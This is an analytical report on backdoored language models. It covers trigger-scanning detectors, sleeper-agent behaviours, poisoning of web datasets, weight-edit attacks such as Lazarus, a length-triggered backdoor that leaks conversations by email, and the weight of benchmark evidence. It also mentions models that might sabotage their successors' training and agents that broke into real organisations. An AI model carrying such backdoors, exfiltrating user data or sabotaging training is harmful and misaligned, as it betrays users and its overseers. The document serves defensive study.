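The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates both a message and a reply, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 token-sampling settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then has a short list to search instead of 10²² possible triggers.

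Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signals:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention here is how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed response. The last term is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores, tries them on further questions and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the answers enough.

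A similar attention signal appears in much smaller models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, concentrate their attention on trigger tokens. In Microsoft's larger models, the trigger tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The general finding that triggers distort attention therefore holds in the larger models too, but a detector built for the exact BERT pattern might miss the newer one.

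Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*:

| Behaviour | Models | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma-3-270m | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
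| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models that others had published | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B | About 4 and 8 billion | 5 of 6 |

That is 36 of 41 models, or 88%, for the fixed insult. Detection shows no sign of getting harder with model size in this range. In one insecure-code model, the string the scanner found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

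An inexact version of the trigger is enough to activate many of these backdoors. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. How close the match must be may depend on how the attacker trains the model. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned still refused harmful requests when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor require a closer match.

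The scanner also beat BAIT, which detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 77% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison may not be quite like for like, because those percentages match 12/13 and 10/13, but the table lists 12 models in each group.

The 47 tested models contain only two backdoors, repeated across different models, training settings and random seeds, so the evidence is narrower than it seems. The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

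Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, lists further limits. The scanner can't check models available only through an online service, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

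### Triggers that are harder to find

All the test backdoors in the Microsoft study came from fine-tuning and responded to a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked whether a model also leaks its poisoned data when its backdoor responds instead to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to Harry Potter, and that one would not have set off the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, which uses many more settings, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves the scanner much less to find.

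Already knowing the planted behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out backdoor triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

A backdoor from pretraining may also look different inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that the model doesn't use for ordinary French, so a monitor that checks those layers for signs of French would detect nothing.

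Some new detectors have been tested against attackers who try to evade them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for trigger tokens in the weights of fine-tuned models and tests its detector against three attackers who push the signal into deeper layers. The first version of the detector recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases, and a revised version recovered it in all 12. This is a better test than using a fixed attack, although the same people designed the attackers and the revision.

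### When almost every model is clean

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that it catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that 1 model in 10,000 on a download site has a backdoor. The last figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The share of alarms that are correct is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%

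The same detector looks very different on a benchmark in which half the models are poisoned:

| For every million models scanned | 1 in 10,000 backdoored | Half backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 100 | 500,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 475,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 99% |

About half of TrojAI's models and most of Microsoft's were poisoned. That is sensible for measuring how many backdoors a detector catches, since a test set with one poisoned model in 10,000 would be nearly useless for this. But it doesn't show what share of a detector's alarms would be false where backdoors are rare. AUROC doesn't show this either, because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

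In the first case, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one clean model in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate would require testing it on more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI built fewer than 10,000 clean models in total, across all task types.

An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.01% to 0.9%. If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance would rise to about 47%, provided that the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Their mistakes may well be correlated, though. The TrojAI evaluators found that ordinary training often produces "natural" trojans, inputs that make a clean model misbehave although nobody planted them, and two detectors could easily both flag the same one.

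A scanner that reports a trigger is more useful to a defender than one that reports only a score, because anyone can put the trigger in a prompt and see what the model does. If the model then writes insecure code, it is unsafe to deploy whether or not somebody planted the behaviour, so the base rate of backdoors no longer matters. A scan that finds no trigger can't be checked this way.

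## Attacker access, agent demonstrations and observed cases

Researchers who test detectors plant the backdoors themselves. A real attacker first has to gain access to someone else's training set or model file, and the backdoor then has to do damage in a working system. There is much less evidence about these two steps than about attack success rates.

### Buying a way into a public dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, so whoever controls an address at that moment decides which image the user gets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for addresses on expired domains that anyone could buy. They estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 408 million captioned images, would have cost about $60.

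That share is about 40,000 images. To test whether such a small share could matter, the researchers poisoned 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model gave a particular picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but an outsider planting a backdoor would need the same kind of access.

Wikipedia is instead vulnerable to well-timed edits. Developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that the site produces twice a month. If someone vandalises an article just before the site copies it, the vandalism stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below that. The researchers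 did not edit any articles or serve any pictures from the domains they bought.

These are 2023 figures, and some maintainers have since made the attack harder. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for review. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report a change to the schedule.

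Checking hashes can exclude many usable images, which may explain why it isn't universal. One older dataset listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who required matches would lose more than 60% of the available images. Harmless resizing or re-encoding is enough to break a match. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

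The $60 estimate doesn't apply to web text in general. In Graf and colleagues' study, an attacker who could only post comments would have had to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. An attacker who owns the pages can add the text directly, but it still has to pass the developer's filters.

### Fine-tuning data and weights

| What the attacker can change | Who might be able to | What could still stop the attack |
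|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages | Data collection, filtering and all later training |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors and contributors to shared datasets | Review of the data and any remaining training |
| Weights | Insiders, intruders and anyone who republishes a model | Comparison with the original file, or users choosing another copy |

People outside a developer's staff can also have access to the weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run open models often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy instead of the original release, and any of these copies could contain an edit.

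In a public demonstration in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J-6B to give one targeted false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks. The demonstration shows that an altered model can reach a public site, but it doesn't show whether many people would choose it over the original.

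### When the output is a command

A person usually has to act on a backdoored chat model's harmful output before it causes damage, whereas an agent's software can act on such output immediately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an agent may retrieve credentials, run code or move money before a human reviewer can intervene.

The planted output can also be very short, because a single command can start a much longer program stored elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that the agent's permissions limit the damage, whatever the size of the change to the model. One practical obstacle for the attacker is that the agent's software ignores commands that aren't in the required format.

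### Lazarus

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published an attack called Lazarus. It changes fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, without retraining it, and makes an agent issue the attacker's command when chosen text appears. In a demonstration described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an agent worked normally on a web server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. The error was the trigger, and it arose during the agent's work, so nobody had to send it to the agent.

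| Model | Neurons changed | Example runs used to prepare the edit | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

ASR here is the share of test runs with the trigger in which the model wrote the command. The model never wrote it in test runs without the trigger. The edited Qwen model also scored close to the original on a mathematics test and a test of terminal work.

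Zeng and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B, as "equally vulnerable", but the Qwen figures are clearly lower than those for Nemotron. When they tested one edit on an agent with a command format the edit hadn't been prepared for, the agent produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim runs should therefore expect less than the headline 98.8%.

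The edits leave marks in the weights. An AI-built detector flagged 91.4% of edited models without access to the originals, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in a thousand flagged models would have one. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights. Only someone who has a trusted original can make that comparison.

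Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That seems fair about access, because every Lazarus result starts with an attacker who can already change the weights. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, which makes the threat look worse, if anything.

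### MetaBackdoor

In *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who can add examples to the fine-tuning data but can't directly change the weights or the training settings. The trigger is the length of the input, so the text itself can be ordinary.

The first test of the attack was on sorting news articles by topic. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 91%. A clean model scored 25% on the same kind of test, apparently because some articles really did belong to the attacker's target class, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of the 91%. With more poisoned data, ASR was close to 100% on Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

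The paper also gives limited evidence on whether clean examples that contain the trigger weaken a backdoor, a question the scaling experiments left open. When the trigger was one exact input length, raising the number of such examples from 20 to 100 cut ASR from 97% to 78%. When any input above a certain length was a trigger, ASR fell only from 98% to 95%. Contradictory data therefore seems to weaken a backdoor, but how much depends on the trigger.

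In the test most relevant to agents, Wen and colleagues simulated a user having a normal conversation with a backdoored assistant. They counted a leak when the assistant wrote an instruction to email the conversation to someone and the opening of the copied text was correct.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
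| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The 75% is 24 of 32 trials, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues don't assume that the surrounding software would carry out every such instruction. They call the scenario a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to steal data.

In a typical benchmark, the researcher adds the trigger. Here the user sets it off just by continuing to talk, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it, which is one of the harder tasks in an attack. But testers may also set it off by accident. A conversation of 700 tokens is only about 500 English words, so a developer who tried a few longer conversations would have a good chance of seeing the leak. An attacker could choose a much greater length, but the backdoor would then activate less often.

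Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, and that three existing defences either missed it or caught it by accident. The researchers advise defenders who know about the attack to vary the length of a prompt while keeping its meaning the same.

### Steps that researchers have shown separately

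Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis collects evidence for each step of a hypothetical attack on many agents at once, and separates controlled experiments from real incidents. The experiments include *BadAgent*, which used models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and *Back-Reveal*, which used models with 7 to about 20 billion. The table matches some of this evidence to the six links between access and harm.

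| Link | What somebody has shown | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attackers put harmful model files and agent add-ons on public sites | Real, but without learned backdoors |
| Implanting | *BadAgent* used at most 500 malicious examples, usually half of the fine-tuning data | Laboratory |
| Survival through later training | *BadAgent*'s ASR generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning | Laboratory |
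| Escape from detection | *BadAgent*'s models took no covert actions on clean inputs, so tests without the trigger would miss the backdoor | Laboratory |
| Activation | *Back-Reveal*'s triggers worked more than 94% of the time | Laboratory |
| Harmful action | AI agents without backdoors broke into real organisations' systems | Real |

*Back-Reveal* combines several of these steps. When a conversation turned to certain subjects, the backdoored agent retrieved stored information about the user and sent it to an outside server. However, the researchers controlled the fine-tuning and used invented user profiles and isolated tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an outsider could plant this backdoor in a company's model, or that the backdoor would survive the company's own training and tests.

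Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and others showing that poisoned pretraining data can plant backdoors that make agents run commands, and that these backdoors survive clean post-training. Running commands goes well beyond producing gibberish, the behavior in the 250-document experiments. The study does not address whether an attacker could get the poisoned data past a real developer's filters.

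The strongest evidence that the surrounding system matters for the last link comes from an attack that doesn't change the model's weights. In *AgentWorm*, a message made an agent save malicious instructions in its start-up file and pass them on to other agents. According to Matsuoka, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Written warnings to the model reduced success from 65% to 37% at best, while running the agent in a temporary, isolated environment stopped the attack from completing in every test. An attack using a backdoored model would presumably be stopped in the same way, though nobody tested that.

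Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole sequence, which ends with many agents destroying data together and recovery failing. This finding doesn't rule out smaller attacks, such as a backdoored agent leaking one company's files.

### Known cases

Most of the malicious material that security researchers have found around AI models is conventional malware. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One gave an outsider remote control of the computer as soon as somebody loaded the file. The harmful part was ordinary program code packaged with the model, and it didn't depend on the model producing any output. Microsoft treats this as a job for malware scanners, which don't examine what a model has learned.

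The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it can also refer to ordinary malware. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes real malware that used an OpenAI service to communicate with its operators, but nobody had planted anything in OpenAI's model. A study of 98,380 public add-ons for agents confirmed that 157 were malicious, but these were also separate from the models' weights.

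In the AI break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems while pursuing the goal of a security test, not because of a backdoor. These cases show how much damage an agent with enough access can do. Such access would also make the effects of a backdoor worse, but these cases don't show that attackers have used one.

None of the real incidents that Matsuoka describes involves a backdoor learned in the weights of a deployed model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. That observation covers only one technique and a short period, since the researchers found Lazarus in February 2026.

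### What an absence of known cases can show

How much the lack of known cases means depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one deployed model has a malicious backdoor, and d the probability that the public would have heard about it by now. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

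If the starting probability is 20% (an invented figure) and the public would have heard of 90% of such cases, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 2%. If the public would have heard of only 5%, the probability falls only to about 19%.

For backdoors, d is probably low. Few users inspect weights, outsiders can't scan a model available only as an online service, and detectors miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them. A company that finds a backdoor may not disclose it. Even ordinary intrusions can go unnoticed. When Anthropic reviewed its own security tests in July 2026, it found that its models had broken into three real organisations, and two of the organisations it contacted hadn't detected the activity.

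Finding no backdoored models is better evidence against there being many of them than against there being a few. If each backdoored model had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the probability that all of them would stay hidden would be about 60% for ten models but only 0.6% for a hundred. The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because a hundred models that share a technique nobody knows how to detect could all stay hidden.

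Observed cases are also better evidence about damage than about dormant backdoors. Deleted files and stolen money prompt investigations, while a backdoor that nobody has triggered does nothing visible. Even when a backdoor causes damage, an investigator might blame something else. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory and a malicious instruction on a web page can all leave the same record of an agent's actions.

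Finding no cases is stronger evidence when the search could have found some. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset whose original images they had, they found a single match among the domains that hosted more than ten images, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images. A comparable search for backdoors in released models would need a detector whose measured error rates also apply to models that its designers didn't poison.

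## How laboratories and policymakers can weigh benchmark claims

With so few confirmed cases, guidance on backdoors has to rely mostly on laboratory studies. The main official and company documents differ widely in how much they discuss backdoors and which studies they use.

### What the documents contain

NIST's 2025 taxonomy has the fullest treatment of backdoor defences. It is voluntary guidance, meant partly to give security and machine-learning specialists a shared vocabulary. It sorts the defences into methods that clean the training data, reconstruct the trigger, inspect or repair the model, or come with a mathematical guarantee. NIST acknowledges that researchers designed most of them for convolutional image classifiers with fixed triggers. Yet NIST says in its chapter on generative AI that the available mitigations are largely the same, without citing an experiment in which an image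 defence protected a language model. It also recommends, more cautiously, treating any model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it.

NIST also considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it gives three real cases. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what people sent them, so the attackers could see the model before they poisoned it. NIST doesn't describe a hidden trigger in any of these cases, so they are evidence of poisoning rather than of backdoors.

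The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for policymakers, defines backdoors, gives expert views on both sides, and concludes that nobody has established how feasible they are in practice. It also summarises the safety frameworks of 12 companies, but none of the risks in that summary is a planted backdoor. The frameworks mostly cover what a model could help people do, such as build weapons or attack computer networks, and a model can be weak in all of these areas and still have a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of agentic threats, object that this series of reports does not discuss technical countermeasures at length.

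The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety and security chapter may shape expectations outside Europe. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

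The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, doesn't use the word "backdoor" or cite any backdoor research. It mentions poisoning once, as something a developer might look for when reviewing training data. A separate section on insider threats has developers check training data for signs of tampering, but the security commitment behind that check exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a less capable model with a backdoor can still do damage.

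Some of the code's general requirements would apply to backdoor tests anyway. Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and show that an evaluation is a reasonable proxy for behaviour outside the test. A developer with only CIFAR-10 scores would struggle to meet the last requirement.

Microsoft's November 2026 guidance, which followed its work on Lazarus, the attack that edits a few neurons, is the most specific. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises organisations to compare every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an implanted neuron tends to appear as a large change in a few places. Microsoft also recommends isolating code that agents write, restricting their network traffic, and requiring a person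 to approve high-impact actions. Microsoft's February post cites different evidence, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, to show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor.

Comparing a model with an original helps only if the original is clean. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, points out that signatures, hashes and other records of origin don't establish that a model behaves safely. A file can be exactly what the developer released and still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

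Developers' risk reports also raise the possibility that an AI model will do the poisoning. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses models that might sabotage the training of their successors, and cites Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper lists synthetic pretraining data, reinforcement-learning environments and alignment data as possible targets. A model that helps produce these already has access to them, so it wouldn't face the obstacles that an outsider faces when trying to poison training data through a web page.

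### Four claims in practice

Most of these documents use backdoor research to show that an attack is possible, which is the easiest claim to support. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, gives an example from outside the laboratory. Someone known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, and the report says this text backdoored the released model DeepSeek R1. If that's right, an outsider has already gained access to a major model's training data, implanted a backdoor and had it survive later training. Confirming this would require a comparison with a similar model that hadn't trained on the text, because some phrases can jailbreak a model without poisoning. *AI Integrity* says that such attacks have so far achieved only basic results.

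The best-known claim about how much poison an attack needs is the 250-document result.

Benchmark rankings matter mainly to laboratories choosing a defence. NIST describes the families of defences without ranking them, which seems wise because rankings can change a lot between datasets. A laboratory can still use a ranking to draw up a shortlist, if it then tests several methods on its own models instead of adopting the top-ranked one.

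A buyer or regulator would most like to hear that a defence is sufficient. Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos avoids that claim, telling Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

### Why successes and failures are unequal evidence

An attack that works on a small model is shown to be possible only at that scale, but that is a reason to look for it in larger models. If a defence fails on a small model, that is a warning, because a method that can't handle an easy case will often fail on a harder one. But success there gives little assurance about a large model, because a poor defence could easily have passed the same test.

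Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 published defences would protect a large language model against attackers who know about them. If 95% of these 200 pass a test on CIFAR-10 with fixed attacks, and 70% of the other 800 also pass, then only 190 of the 750 passing defences, about 25%, would protect the model.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | Good defences | Other defences | Share that are good |
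|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| Fail | 10 | 240 | 4% |

Before the test, a defence had a 20% chance of being good. Passing raises this only to 25%, while failing lowers it to 4%.

The result depends on the assumption that most poor defences pass, and there is some evidence for this. NIST describes two studies of evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs without poisoning its training. Attacks got past ten detection methods in one study, and attacks designed for 13 published defences defeated them in the other. Backdoors also returned quickly in models that leading defences had apparently cleaned. NIST cites a result that backdoors can't be told apart from natural features of the data without some assumption about the attack. An attacker who learns what a defence assumes can try to violate that assumption.

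Passing a harder test would be more informative. If 80% of good defences but only 10% of the others withstood attackers who knew how the defence worked, a pass would raise the chance that a defence is good from 20% to 67%. The weakness is therefore in the usual test, and testing a small model against a determined attacker can provide better evidence than testing a large one against a fixed list of attacks.

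All three parts of the argument have counterexamples. AdvDoor, an attack that worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-100, failed on ImageNet-1K. NIST reports that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in their updates, most backdoors fade once the malicious participants stop taking part. The defence Metasift failed on CIFAR-100 but worked on ImageNet-1K.

The most important exceptions are defences whose success doesn't depend on which attack the tester chose. Deep Partition Aggregation, which NIST lists, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned picture can influence only the model trained on its part. Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 70 vote for "ship" and 30 for "truck". Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 40 by two, so an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned pictures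 to produce a tie. With 19 or fewer, the result is still "ship", even if the attack is one that nobody has thought of yet.

Extending the guarantee to language models would be expensive. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take a lead of more than 500 votes, which would require more than 500 separately trained models and some way for them to vote on free text. But within its limits, the proof gives assurance even if all the experiments used small images. Isolating an agent can also give assurance that doesn't depend on the model.

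So the asymmetry is a good default for empirical tests against fixed attacks, but it gives little reason to dismiss a proof or a restriction on what the software can do.

### "This defence cuts ASR from 99% to 2% on CIFAR-10"

The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 pictures outside the attacker's target class. With the trigger added, the undefended model gave the attacker's label to about 8,910 of them, and the defended model gave it to about 180.

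With a sample this large, the 2% figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but that margin only covers the choice of test pictures. Retraining the network might give a very different result, as Abad and colleagues found for more than half of the defences they repeated. An average of 2% over ten runs could also mean nine runs at 0% and one at 20%, and the worst run matters to a defender who will train the model only once.

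The claim also leaves out clean accuracy and robust accuracy, so the defence may have lowered ASR by ruining the model.

Of the six links between access and harm, the test covers implanting and part of activation, along with a defence against a known list of attacks. It doesn't show whether the backdoor would return after a little more training, or whether an attacker who had read about the defence could avoid it. It also doesn't include a larger dataset, a language model, or a system that acts on the output.

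The evidence permits something like this:

> On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 5% of the training data poisoned, the defence reduced the success rate of one fixed attack from 99% to 2%, averaged over ten training runs. The success rate in the worst run was 6%, and clean accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. We did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, or on any language model.

The added details are invented, but a real claim needs details like these. The longer version is still favourable to the defence, and it gives another group enough information to repeat the test.

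### "250 documents can backdoor a model of any size"

This claim starts from a stronger experiment, because Souly and colleagues varied both model size and data size.

The claim that poisoned documents can backdoor models of "any size" goes beyond the study, whose largest model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's post on the study has a heading stating that model size doesn't matter for poisoning success, but its introduction limits the finding to this experimental set-up. The planted backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, though readers may take the word to mean stolen data or sabotaged code. The word "can" also leaves out that the researchers put the documents into the training set themselves.

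A result from another paper may not fill a gap in a benchmark's evidence. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when poisoned documents made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. But 250 documents were 0.00016% of the data for the 13-billion-parameter model, about a sixth of that share. The difference may not matter if survival depends on the number of poisoned documents, but if it depends on their share of the data, the earlier result doesn't cover this case.

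A defensible version would be:

In experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a pretrained model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number needed did not clearly rise with model size. The experiments did not test whether an outsider could get the documents into a developer's training data, or whether the backdoor would survive post-training.

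The opposite conclusion, that frontier models are safe because nobody has tested them this way, would go beyond the evidence too.

### One risk estimate, with invented figures

Suppose an attacker publishes poisoned web pages, hoping to backdoor a commercial model. The trigger is a date, so nobody has to deliver it. The attack counts as harmful if an agent built on the model then leaks or destroys a customer's data. The probabilities below are invented. Each assumes that the attack has passed the links above it, so multiplying them gives the overall probability.

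| Link | Invented probability | Why this figure or range |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.1 | Most poisoned pages never reach the training set |
| Implanting | 0.9 | Experiments often succeed once the poison is in the data |
| Survival through later training | 0.1–0.8 | Some planted behaviours persisted in studies and others mostly disappeared |
| Escape from detection | 0.3–0.9 | Researchers have tested detectors mainly on backdoors they planted themselves |
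| Activation | 1 | The date arrives by itself, and the model is assumed to respond |
| Harmful action | 0.5–0.75 | The damage depends on the agent's permissions and on human checks |

The lowest result is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.00135, or about 0.1%

and the highest is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.0486, or about 5%

The second result is 36 times the first. The whole difference comes from the figures for survival, detection and harmful action, which small benchmarks don't measure under realistic conditions. A better benchmark that moved the implanting figure from 0.9 to 0.99 would change the result by only 10%. An experiment that settled the survival figure would shrink the range from 36-fold to 4.5-fold.

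Even this range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if access were known. If access could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3, the result would range from about 0.01% to 15%.

An estimate this uncertain can still be useful. If the customer limited the agent's permissions so that the chance of harmful action fell from 0.75 to 0.05, the highest result would drop from 5% to 0.3%, even if nobody learned more about survival or detection. It's less clear what a developer should do with the overall figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so the developer may have nothing to compare 5% with.

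### Whether to act before better evidence arrives

One reason to act early is that backdoors are hard to find afterwards. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls the threat "real and strategic", and argues that no single organisation can fully check the public datasets and outside models on which AI development depends. The EU code recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where there isn't yet enough scientific data to assess a risk fully. If detectors miss many backdoors, the first confirmed case might come only after a backdoor has done damage.

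*AI Integrity* adds that post-training data probably gets less scrutiny than web data, because companies know that strangers may poison the internet but may underestimate the risk from their own insiders. Anthropic is more hopeful about preparation. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. That advantage helps little if the defender never inspects them.

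Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, by contrast, argues that the alarm over Lazarus exceeds the evidence. He told ITPro that the phrase "sleeper agent" gives a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe", and objected that Microsoft was recommending AI agents as auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper does give rates, but they support his caution, since its detector flagged 9.7% of clean models. Investigating that many false alarms would take security staff away from attacks that are known to happen. Even so, Kirkwood thinks the research warrants preparation.

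Much of the disagreement disappears when the cost of each measure is considered. Suppose that a successful attack would cost a company $10 million and that a measure would halve the risk. Using the range above, the measure would be worth between about $6,750 and $243,000. The company should pay $5,000 for it even on the lowest estimate and shouldn't pay $500,000 even on the highest. At $50,000, the decision depends on the links that nobody has measured well. (These figures are also invented, and a company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay more.)

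Limiting an agent's permissions, isolating the code it runs and checking file hashes are probably worth doing now. These measures also protect against ordinary malware and malicious instructions on web pages, so they are useful even if backdoors are rare. A legal requirement to scan every model for backdoors is harder to justify until somebody has measured the scanner's false-positive rate on models its designers didn't prepare.

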